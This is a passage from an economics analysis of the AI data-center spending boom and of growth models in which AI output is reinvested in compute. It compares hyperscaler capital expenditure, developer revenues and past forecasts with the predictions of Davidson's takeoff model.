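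Order books can mislead in a similar way. Google can justify new data centers with the roughly $121.3 billion it can expect from its cloud contract with Anthropic. But Anthropic can pay only if its revenue grows or investors keep supporting it. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as partners obtaining finance, finishing their facilities and getting regulators' approval. A lender may finance a data center because Anthropic has promised to rent it, even though the promise takes effect only if the lender agrees to the financing. Anthropic has warned that tighter credit could delay or reduce some of this capacity, or make it more expensive.

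The amounts in Anthropic's case aren't evidence that suppliers created most of the demand. The seven companies supplied 22% of the money in the November share sales and paid the same $83 a share as the public, so other investors evidently accepted the price too. But $26.0 billion would cover more than a third of the compute payments due by September 2027. Suppliers can also help in less visible ways than buying shares, such as leasing equipment, accepting later payment or guaranteeing a customer's debt.

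### Is revenue growing fast enough?

The optimistic reading starts with Anthropic, whose revenue went from less than its compute costs to nearly twice them in under a year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used very little of its investors' money. On this view, Anthropic needed outside money for a few years to build a business that now funds itself. OpenAI sells similar products, so its losses may have more to do with the company itself than with AI in general.

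Pessimists can point out that Anthropic's success depends partly on the hyperscalers' negative cash flow. If the hyperscalers charged enough rent to recover their investment quickly, Anthropic's costs would be higher. Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow. It is also starting to buy chips for data centers that others operate, which will require much more of its own capital. Price competition would hurt all developers at once, and most of their customers are free to switch.

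The two readings differ mainly over how quickly revenue will grow. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was about $108 billion, annualized. If developers pay 58% of their revenue to hyperscalers, as Anthropic's compute bill suggests, they would need about $520 billion in annual revenue to supply the $300 billion in Goldman's estimate. The table shows when the two companies would reach $520 billion, and Goldman's $1 trillion, at different growth rates.

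| Combined revenue growth per year | $520 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 50% | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| 25% | late 2033 | mid-2036 |

These dates would be earlier if the calculation included other developers and the AI services that hyperscalers sell directly. But the targets would rise if the companies kept increasing their investment.

If revenue doubles each year, users would be spending $1 trillion a year at about the time S&P expects hyperscalers' cash flow to recover. At 50% annual growth, much of the equipment bought in 2026 would wear out or become obsolete before spending reached that level, and investors would have to pay for its replacement too. Recent growth has been far above both rates, which supports the optimistic view for now. But two years of rapid growth from a small base are weak evidence about the next four, and OpenAI's difficulty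 in closing its funding round suggests that some investors already doubt growth will stay that fast.

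## Was the AI spending boom that began in 2024 the predicted wake-up?

In the FTM, wake-up comes once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and spending on chips, training runs and research then grows faster. Spending by the largest technology companies began growing much faster in 2024, and the break from the earlier trend was sharper than Davidson expected. But it came before AI had automated anywhere near 6% of tasks, and much of the extra money has gone on higher prices.

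### What companies have spent

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the boom. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts their combined capital expenditure at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, including equipment acquired through finance leases. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that they spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

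The figures for earlier years are rougher. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $158 billion for 2022. It defines spending differently, but its 2025 total of $411 billion is close to the one above. The best guide for 2023 is Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which uses companies' financial filings and adds Oracle to the group. The five companies spent $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, about four times their quarterly spending when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That implies about $35 billion a quarter in early 2023, which suggests roughly $150 billion for the full year.

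The market research firm TrendForce covers a wider group of nine cloud companies, which adds Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026, it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

The table uses GATE's figure of $105 trillion for GWP in every year, so the early shares are slightly too low and the late ones slightly too high. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so TrendForce's 106% appears as 72%.

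| Year | Four US companies | Share of GWP | Growth rate | Nine cloud companies | Share of GWP | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $158 billion | 0.15% | | | | |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | 0.14% | −5% | | | |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 0.24% | 51% | | | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 0.40% | 51% | $465 billion | 0.44% | |
| 2026 (expected) | $730 billion | 0.70% | 56% | $957 billion | 0.91% | 72% |
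| 2027 (forecast) | $1 trillion | 0.95% | 31% | over $1.5 trillion | over 1.4% | 47% |

TrendForce's total is hard to reconcile with the companies' own forecasts. Subtracting the four American companies' figures from it leaves about $50 billion for the other five in 2025 and $227 billion in 2026, so those five would have to more than quadruple their spending in a year. TrendForce may count costs that the companies leave out, or expect them to spend more than they plan. The companies' own figures are a safer basis for estimating growth.

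Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only 65% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscalers' 2026 spending would go to AI, which Silicon Canals calculates as roughly $540 billion for the four companies.

A simple check gives a similar answer. If the companies would have spent $150 billion a year without the boom, the other $580 billion in 2026 would be for AI, or 79% of the total. The same method gives about $100 billion for AI in 2024 and $266 billion in 2025, so AI spending would have more than doubled in both 2025 and 2026. Ordinary spending would probably have grown too, so this method overestimates AI spending.

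Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their $540 billion is also 71% of AI spending, the world total is about $760 billion. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year. World spending on AI in 2026 is therefore probably between 0.7% and 1% of GWP.

### The break from the earlier trend

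The four companies' spending was already growing quickly before the boom. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, their spending rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, an instantaneous growth rate of 27% a year. Growth continued at about the same pace until 2022 and stopped in 2023. Since then, spending has grown by more than 50% a year, roughly twice the old rate.

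Part of the jump in 2024 made up for a weak 2023. But even from 2022 to 2026, spending grew 38% a year, well above the earlier trend.

The companies sped up at different times. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its spending by 45% in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud business were still cutting theirs. Google followed with a 63% increase in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT launched. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building program and gave up some leases, then changed course again. This looks more like the gradual wake-up Scott Alexander described than a single sudden change.

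The FTM has almost no such break, since growth in world spending on compute rises only from about 20% to 22%. But those rates measure growth in the number of chips, so a fair comparison has to exclude price increases.

### Spending moved before automation did

The FTM's trigger of 6% of cognitive tasks corresponds to work worth about $3 trillion a year. In 2024, when spending took off, OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year, equivalent to 0.2% of cognitive tasks. Customers usually pay less for AI than its work is worth to them, and other companies sell AI too, but the total value of AI's work would have to be 28 times the two companies' revenue to reach the trigger.

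Automation on that scale should also raise productivity. By the reasoning Davidson applied to 20% of tasks, automating 6% would raise output by about 6%, or perhaps 3% after allowing for physical work that AI can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find no effect that large. They report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. They consider AI's effect on overall productivity small so far, and think the recent pickup in US productivity growth probably has older causes.

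GDP figures need more care, because building data centers raises GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centers and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. That was 1.3% of GDP above the 2015 to 2022 trend. But Furman assumes that companies import about three quarters of the extra equipment and buildings, and imports don't add to US GDP. He therefore estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

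AI has also pushed up share prices, and people spend more when their shares are worth more. Including this effect, Furman puts the gain at 0.6% of GDP and the fall in unemployment at 0.3 percentage points. If data-center investment levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the buildout alone would raise GDP by 0.45% by the end of 2028. If investment instead keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP each year, the buildout would raise GDP by 0.7%. The effect is larger for the world than for the United States because imported equipment adds to output in the countries that make it.

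None of these gains comes from AI doing people's work. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves the effect out of the simulation.

The FTM's trigger, however, depends on what AI could readily do, and businesses may take years to adopt what is possible. With Davidson's default settings, the trigger requires more than two million times the effective compute of the largest training run of mid-2022. If spending on the largest run grew 2.5-fold annually, while algorithms became three times as efficient and chips improved by about 30%, effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. It would then have grown 100-fold by mid-2024 and perhaps 25,000-fold by the end of 2026, still too little to reach the trigger.

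Davidson may have overestimated the compute needed for automation. AI in late 2026 can complete long software projects, and it could plausibly take over 6% of cognitive tasks if organizations spent a year adapting to it. The same claim is much harder to defend for AI in 2024. That year the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would affect only 4.6% of all tasks within ten years (cited in Cunningham, 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). On that view, investors began a historic boom at least a decade before AI would reach the trigger.

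Davidson's text describes events better than his equations do. He expected impressive demonstrations to persuade investors early, and ChatGPT seems to have done that. A modeler could reproduce the boom's timing by cutting the trigger from 6% to well below 1%, but the trigger would then stand in for investors' expectations rather than measure progress they could see in the economy.

### More chips, or more expensive ones?

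TrendForce forecasts AI server shipments and revenue separately. It expects shipments to grow 32% in 2026 and almost 36% in 2027, or 28% and 31% as instantaneous rates. It expects revenue to grow far faster, from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, an instantaneous rate of 65%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more in 2027 than in 2026. Slightly less than half of the revenue growth would come from selling more servers, and the rest from higher prices.

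A more expensive server can also be better. Suppliers increasingly sell whole racks of the newest processors, which do more work than the servers they replace. The FTM would count that improvement as growth in FLOP per dollar. But TrendForce also points to shortages and higher component prices, especially for memory. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, likewise finds that AI demand has pushed up prices over the past two years, so buyers of consumer electronics now pay more.

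In October TrendForce raised its forecast of spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, attributes the increase mainly to more expensive servers, shortages that raise the price of parts, and suppliers who want payment in advance. None of these puts more chips in data centers. Because of the advance payments, some of the money companies spend in 2027 will buy equipment that arrives in later years.

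Shipments have still grown faster than the FTM's 22%, though well within the 10% to 40% range that Davidson considered plausible. They probably can't keep growing this fast, because suppliers can make more AI servers by making fewer of other kinds only for a while. In the second quarter of 2026, companies bought only 15% more servers of all types than a year earlier, an instantaneous growth rate of 14%, while server revenue rose 52%. Davidson left the AI chip market out of his estimate because of this kind of displacement.

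Some evidence points the other way. The computer maker Dell doubled its revenue from AI servers in a year and attributed this mainly to selling more servers, and less to higher prices. Dell could have taken sales from competitors, so its results may not represent the industry. If newer servers hold more chips than older ones, as they may, the number of chips sold has also grown faster than the number of servers sold.

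Davidson was right that supply would become the limit. Packaging and high-speed memory held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold.

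### Training runs and research

In the FTM, wake-up affects the largest training run most. Few developers now publish what their runs cost, but the size of the largest data center gives some idea of how big a run could be. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, an instantaneous growth rate of 119% a year. Subtracting about 28% for better chips leaves roughly 91% for spending, close to the FTM's 97% after wake-up.

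The spending boom that began in 2024 isn't strong evidence of a wake-up, because the largest training runs were growing quickly long before then. Davidson already expected spending on them to grow at about 75% a year until 2030. Data center spending is also an imprecise measure of spending on a single run, since a company may use a data center for many purposes at once or spread one run over several sites.

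The largest training runs may not be taking a bigger share of the world's compute. Capacity at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, similar to Epoch AI's estimate for the world's capacity to run models. Better software may account for part of the growth in world capacity, so the share could have risen somewhat. But Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Those developers still have room to concentrate chips in a single run, so most of the jump that the FTM predicts at wake-up could still be to come.

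Research spending is harder to test, because capital expenditure doesn't include research budgets. Algorithms have improved faster than the FTM predicts. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that models become three times as efficient each year, an instantaneous rate of 110%, compared with 31% in the FTM after wake-up. At Davidson's default of 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research, research would have to grow at 88% a year to explain this. But he allows for 0.8 to 5 doublings, and at 5, research growing at 22% a year would be enough. The efficiency gains therefore aren't enough to tell whether research spending sped up.

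Because of the research lag, it is too early to see any effect on hardware progress. In the earlier example, switching to the FTM's faster research growth in 2024 would have raised growth in FLOP per dollar only from 26% to 33% by 2026. Price increases on this scale would easily hide the difference.

### How dated forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI spending have turned out too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected world investment in AI to be about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion around 2026 and $2 trillion around 2028. His 2024 figure was about right. The four companies spent roughly $100 billion on AI that year, and the largest hyperscalers then owned about 63% of AI compute, which implies a world total near $160 billion. His 2026 figure was too low by at least a third. To reach $2 trillion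 in 2028, spending now has to grow only 35% to 48% a year, slower than its recent pace.

Goldman Sachs economists were more cautious in March 2023, when they thought US investment in AI might approach 1% of GDP by 2030. According to Furman's figures, extra investment in data centers had already passed 1% of GDP in 2026.

The *Takeoff speeds report* cites extrapolations in which the market for AI chips grows from about $20 billion to $300 billion by 2030. Sales will pass $300 billion in 2026 if chips make up at least 63% of the price of an AI server. Davidson's forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would cost $4 billion also looks low. A developer will spend that much on a run around 2027 if costs keep growing 92% a year from the estimated $400 million for GPT-4.5.

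Even forecasts made a few months ahead have needed large corrections. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc (2025), a blog for communications engineers, reported that the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend $600 billion in 2026. In January, four of them planned to spend about $640 billion in total, and those four will now probably spend at least $720 billion.

| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Outcome so far |
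|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US AI investment near 1% of GDP by 2030 | 1.3% of GDP above trend in 2026 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI chip market of about $300 billion by 2030 | AI server sales of $479 billion in 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | $500 billion worldwide around 2026 | $760 billion to $1 trillion |
| IEEE ComSoc | December 2025 | $600 billion from five companies in 2026 | at least $720 billion from four |
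| Epoch AI | February 2026 | $155.1 billion from five companies in the first quarter | $156.1 billion |

Epoch AI's forecast came closest, but it extended a trend by only one quarter. That trend, 70% growth a year, gives $770 billion for the five companies in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Rising prices also make the older forecasts look worse than they were, because a forecast of the number of chips would have been closer than a forecast of spending.

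### A wake-up, a bet or a bubble

The case for a full wake-up is that these companies can hardly spend any faster out of their own earnings. Meta put 44% of its 2025 revenue into capital expenditure, and Microsoft 39%. Epoch AI finds that the five companies' cash spending on capital has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grows 23%. In the twelve months to the end of the third quarter of 2026, the four largest had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that projects a buildout of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, more than earlier booms in railroads, highways and telecommunications.

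Other kinds of investment have shrunk at the same time. Furman reports that US private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for costs, spending on new factories fell 22% in the past year. GATE's planner similarly shifts investment from ordinary capital to AI, but high interest rates and other causes could also explain the US declines.

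The spending is still small compared with what full automation would be worth. It is at most 1% of GWP, which is a tenth of the FTM's cap and a much smaller fraction of what GATE's planner would spend. Executives also justify it with more ordinary goals. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business could earn $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. That would be extraordinary for one company, but only a fiftieth of what the world's workers earn. Fitzgerald, who counts the companies' mentions of superintelligence when they report results, found none by Amazon or Google in the third quarter. This is weak evidence, because executives have reasons to sound sober in front of shareholders. Still, they seem to be preparing for a very large market in AI services rather than for explosive economic growth.

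Rapid spending growth doesn't prove that investors expect a takeoff, because competition of the kind Golub described may lead companies to spend more than their beliefs about AI alone would justify. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that for Google the risk of investing too little is far greater than the risk of investing too much. Google earns most of its money from search, and AI could take over part of that business, so Google has to invest even if it isn't sure that AI will be profitable. Meta says its Muse models are expensive to run and expects them to become profitable only after large efficiency gains and more revenue.

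Those who see a bubble focus on how quickly the equipment loses value. IEEE ComSoc quotes an argument from BCA Research, an investment research firm, that the five largest hyperscalers planned to add $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030. If these lost 20% of their value each year, the cost would be $400 billion a year, more than the companies' combined profits in 2025. The 20% rate looks too high by the companies' own accounting. Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last much longer. If the data centers last 20 years on average, the assets would lose about 13% of their value each year, or $250 billion. But the $2 trillion figure is now too low, since four of the companies will probably spend more than that from 2025 to 2027. And if new chips make old ones uncompetitive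 within three or four years, the 13% rate is also too low.

Investors have become more critical. Alphabet confirmed its spending plans in October 2026 while its advertising growth slowed, and it lost almost $500 billion of market value after publishing its results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). A fall in share prices makes further spending harder to finance, but it doesn't show that the data centers will lose money. In Furman's model, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year if the buildout and the gains in AI shares both disappeared. That is well short of a recession, though he questions whether the model is right about this.

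The evidence best fits a partial wake-up in which spending outpaced AI's earnings. This could still be a bubble, because investors can be right about a technology and pay too much for it. For someone using the FTM, the important question is whether spending will accelerate again. If 2024 was the whole wake-up, the model's faster growth rates already apply, and investors have already fully changed their minds about AI. If companies so far see AI only as a profitable new line of business, clear evidence that it can do most cognitive work could make spending jump again, as far as the supply of chips and power allows.

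## What happens when the output AI produces is invested in more compute?

So far, companies have paid for AI compute out of an economy that AI has barely changed. If AI came to do much of the world's work, it would enlarge that economy. Part of the output AI produced would buy compute and other machines, which would produce more output. How fast this loop can run depends mainly on how much work still needs people and how much of the extra output people choose to invest.

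### While people still do part of the work

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats production as a list of necessary tasks. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest. Output is then

Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here K is the stock of capital, including compute, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. Doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^f, which is less than two as long as people still do some of the work. Each extra machine adds less output than the last because human work hasn't grown with the capital stock.

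Because of these diminishing returns, investing a larger share of output can't raise growth forever. Capital builds up until the extra investment all goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth then falls back to the rate at which workers become more productive. But the economy ends up larger than it would have been, and the gain rises steeply with automation.

| Share of tasks machines do | Output gain from doubling capital | Long-run output if the investment share doubles |
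|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 1.6 times as high |
| 70% | 62% | 5 times as high |
| 90% | 87% | 512 times as high |
| 100% | 100% | no limit |

The gain also takes longer to arrive when machines do more of the tasks. If 10% of capital wears out each year and workers' productivity grows 2% a year, the ratio of capital to output takes about 10 years to cover half the distance to its new level when machines do 40% of tasks, and about 58 years when they do 90%. An economy close to full automation could therefore grow unusually fast for decades before the remaining human work slowed it down.

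This formula lets output rise without limit as capital does, which is a fairly optimistic assumption. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that even unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.5. At that value, if machines could do a set of tasks in unlimited quantities, output would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − c), where c is those tasks' current share of all costs. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Cognitive work is a third of the economy, so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50%.

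If machines could never do 5% of tasks, the same elasticity would limit the gain from automating the other 95% to a factor of 20. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. A 20-fold increase would still be the largest boom in history, so a few tasks that machines can't do would limit the size of a growth explosion but wouldn't necessarily prevent one.

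Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect very little to happen soon. They measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the US economy from 1950 to 2023 and use the results to simulate the future. In the simulation, AI and other automation speed up growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. By contrast, US GDP is 32% higher by 2030 in the extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

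Weak links alone can't explain such a slow acceleration. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to Jones and Tonetti's, yet world output in GATE grows by 23% in 2027. The models differ much more in how fast machines take over tasks. The historical pace is a reasonable starting point, but no past machine could learn most cognitive tasks within a few years of each other. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers very preliminary, since they relied on ChatGPT to estimate past automation. Halving that estimate would greatly reduce the share of past growth they attribute to automation.

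### When machines can do every task

Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, extra capital no longer has to wait for people. If each unit of capital produces q units of output a year, then

Y = qK

People invest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. The capital stock therefore changes by

sY − dK = sqK − dK

Dividing by K gives its growth rate, and output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to capital:

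g = sq − d

Growth doesn't depend on the size of the capital stock, so it doesn't slow as machines accumulate. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the most-cited numerical example. It assumes that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year (q = 0.5) and that 10% of capital wears out each year (d = 0.10). In the long run, people in the model invest 56% of output, so output grows at 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18% a year and doubles in a little under four years. If they invested only 25%, output would grow at 2.5% a year, hardly faster than rich economies grow today. Below 20%, investment wouldn't replace the machines that wear out.

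Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. At the world's current gross saving rate of about 27%, Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would grow at 3.5%. Depreciation is 10% throughout the table.

| Share of output invested | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 40% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 56% | 4% | 18% | 46% |

Latham-Proença says there is no credible estimate of q for a capital stock of robots, data centers, power systems, mines and factories that can reproduce themselves. GATE's starting values imply a ratio of output to capital of 0.23, and that output includes people's contribution. Automation could raise the ratio a great deal if robots and chips can do people's work cheaply. Davidson expects growth of at least 30% a year, which would require a q of about 0.7 with Korinek and Suh's investment share and depreciation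 rate. Latham-Proença also points out that very different assumptions can produce the same 18% growth. An investment share of 25% would be enough if q were 0.92 and depreciation were 5%.

So the 18% is an illustration and shouldn't be used as a forecast. It is also the growth rate of an economy with only one good, which people can either eat or turn into machines. With many goods, measured growth depends on how statisticians weight them. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle advance vastly faster without much change in measured GDP growth.

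### How Korinek and Suh's economy gets there

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures for an economy that starts with machines doing about 61% of tasks and workers receiving two thirds of income. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows at about 2%, much as it has in the past. In the second, machines can do every task after 20 years, and in the third, after 5. In the fourth, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains.

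If machines could suddenly do every task in the starting economy, but there were no more of them than before, output would rise by only about 31%. The rest of the growth has to come from building more machines.

The loop can reach full strength before machines can do every task. With the starting capital stock, this happens once they can do 82% of tasks. Firms then have too few machines for all the work machines could do, so they keep some people on those tasks. An extra machine adds as much to output as an extra worker, and returns to capital stop diminishing. Wages fall to what a machine earns, which happens after about three years in the five-year scenario.

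In the fourth scenario, this doesn't last. By around the ninth year, people have built enough machines for all the tasks machines can do. Human labor then becomes scarce again, wages recover, and extra capital goes back to bringing diminishing returns. A few years of very rapid growth would therefore be weak evidence that human labor had permanently stopped limiting the economy.

### Why would anyone invest 56%?

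Korinek and Suh derive the 56% from the choices of a typical household, which they assume has preferences like those of GATE's planner. The household decides how much to invest by comparing the return on machines with what it gives up by waiting to consume.

At q = 0.5, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year and loses 10 cents of its value, a net return of 40%. The household keeps shifting consumption into the future until the Ramsey rule holds, with the net return on machines in place of the interest rate. Korinek and Suh set impatience at 4% and γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 2, so consumption grows at (40% − 4%) / 2 = 18%. In the long run, output and capital must grow at the same rate. Rearranging g = sq − d then gives the investment share:

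s = (g + d) / q = (0.18 + 0.10) / 0.5 = 56%

Of this, 20 percentage points go to replacing worn-out machines and 36 to adding new ones. Before full automation, a dollar of extra capital produces only about 16 cents a year, so the household has far less reason to save.

The result depends heavily on γ, which economists can't measure precisely.

| γ | Long-run growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
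| 1 | 36% | 92% |
| 2 | 18% | 56% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |
| 4 | 9% | 38% |

A model with a fixed saving rate leaves out this response. Suppose two fully automated economies each produce 100 units of output. The first invests 25% of its output and consumes 75 units, while the second invests 56% and consumes 44. The second economy's consumption overtakes the first's after about three and a half years. After ten years, the first produces 128 units and the second produces 605.

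Waiting three and a half years for such a gain would require a large initial sacrifice. If full automation arrived overnight in Korinek and Suh's model, the household would cut its consumption by about a fifth to buy more machines. Many real people couldn't do that, especially if their wages had just collapsed, as they do in the model. Voters might also prefer to take the gains from AI as higher consumption, for instance through larger public pensions, which would slow the reinvestment loop.

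In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026), Trammell and Korinek conclude that higher returns could either raise or lower saving. People gain more from each dollar they save, but they also expect to be richer and so have less need to save. Saving also depends on who receives the income. People who live mainly on income from capital currently save more than people who live on wages, and automation shifts income toward them. If capital owners invested half their income and workers invested nothing, investment would rise from 17% of output when owners receive a third of income to about 50% when they receive nearly all of it, without anyone becoming more patient.

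Some economists expect the opposite. In several models that Trammell and Korinek cite, retired people own most of the capital and prefer to spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the blogger aleximas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces saving so much that the capital stock shrinks (s falls below d / q in the growth formula). The same post describes a collapse in demand, in which most people can't afford what machines make, the owners already have all they want, and firms stop investing. That collapse requires owners who want neither more goods for themselves nor more power, influence or wealth for later. Some may feel that way, but a few who don't would be enough to keep investment going, and their share of the economy would grow.

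### Land, energy and building time

Machines also need land, minerals and energy, and no one can produce more land by investing. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5%, with no clear upward trend. If fixed inputs kept a 5% share and capital could do everything else, output per unit of capital would fall by about 11% each time the capital stock grew tenfold. With Korinek and Suh's other values, growth would slow from 18% to 15% after a tenfold increase in capital, and to about 10% after a thousandfold increase. With a 10% share, it would slow to 12% and then 4%.

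These inputs would therefore slow the loop gradually, at least while the economy could find ways to use them more sparingly. Korinek and Suh find that growth eventually stops when they add a fixed input, but they hold technology constant. In Trammell and Korinek's version, technology keeps improving, and reinvestment amplifies it:

long-run growth = growth of technology / income share of fixed inputs

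If the fixed input earned 5% of income, technology that improved 1% a year would support 20% growth. Today the fixed input is in effect human labor, which earns about two thirds of income, so the same improvement supports only 1.5% growth.

If each unit of output required a fixed amount of some scarce input, output would hit a hard limit instead. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is near, because humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. That is a good argument about the long run, but it is less helpful for the next ten years, when solar panels, power lines and permits are likely to be in short supply, rather than sunlight.

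The formula g = sq − d also assumes that investment becomes working capital immediately. In practice, the machines that start work today come from the output of earlier years, when the economy was smaller. If construction takes T years, the growth rate has to satisfy

g + d = sq × e^(−gT)

With Korinek and Suh's values, a one-year delay cuts growth from 18% to about 14%. A two-year delay, roughly the time chip factories took in Epoch AI's data, cuts it to 12%, and a five-year delay to about 8%. Delays reduce growth more when the economy would otherwise grow faster, because each year of waiting then forgoes more output. AI might shorten delays by planning and building faster, but concrete would still need time to set and regulators would still have to approve the site.

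Latham-Proença assumes that the transition to full automation takes 15 years. In his account, AI research and software-intensive industries change within a few years, and construction, power, factories, logistics and regulation take roughly another decade. He calls this a rough story, and the model does not determine the timeline.

### How the models divide the money

In the FTM, AI's output has little direct effect on how much the world reinvests in compute, because spending after wake-up grows at a preset 22% a year however much AI has grown the economy. The feedback loop comes mainly from AI's work making chips and doing research, which lets the same money achieve more.

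In GATE, the planner can reinvest any share of AI's output in more compute. The planner cuts consumption early on, which makes growth much faster than it would be at today's saving rates.

Jones and Tonetti assume that fixed shares of output are invested in capital and research. Investment therefore grows with the economy, but the shares don't rise when returns do. This rules out a spending wake-up and probably makes growth in their model accelerate somewhat too slowly. The effect may be modest, since weak links also hold down the returns that would lead people to invest more.

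The FTM and GATE separate compute from other capital. Jones and Tonetti don't, and Korinek and Suh do so only in an extension, where machines suddenly become able to do a large group of tasks, but only with compute that no one has built yet. At first, all new investment goes into compute because it earns far more than ordinary capital. As compute takes over these tasks, wages fall. Once it has replaced everyone who did them, its return drops until it matches that of other capital, and from then on people invest in both. A high compute share would then be a phase of the takeoff. The shift toward data centers and away from other US investment in 2025 and 2026 resembles the start of that phase, although Korinek and Suh warn that the phase may last a long time.

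Compute also wears out or becomes obsolete faster than most capital. GATE assumes it depreciates by 30% a year. If compute made up a fifth of the capital stock and everything else depreciated by 5% a year, average depreciation would be 10%, the same as Korinek and Suh's figure. If compute made up half, the average would be 17.5%, and an economy that invested 56% of output at q = 0.5 would grow at 10.5% instead of 18%. This calculation overstates the slowdown, since chips become obsolete mainly because better ones replace them, and better chips raise q.

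The loop can work even if only some industries are automated. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make all capital goods, such as chips, robots and power plants, while people still do much of the work behind consumer goods and services. In this economy, capital can grow as fast as under full automation. If capital contributes a third of the value of consumer goods, capital growth of 18% a year raises consumption by 6% a year. Teachers and nurses could keep their jobs through such a takeoff. The main question for investment would be how soon AI and robots could run the industries that supply data centers.

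### When the output also pays for research

In the simplest version of the loop, q stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. But people can also invest AI's output in research that raises q by making each machine more productive. If q started at 0.5 and rose 5% a year, the growth rate of an economy that invested 56% of its output would rise from 18% in the first year to 36% after ten years.

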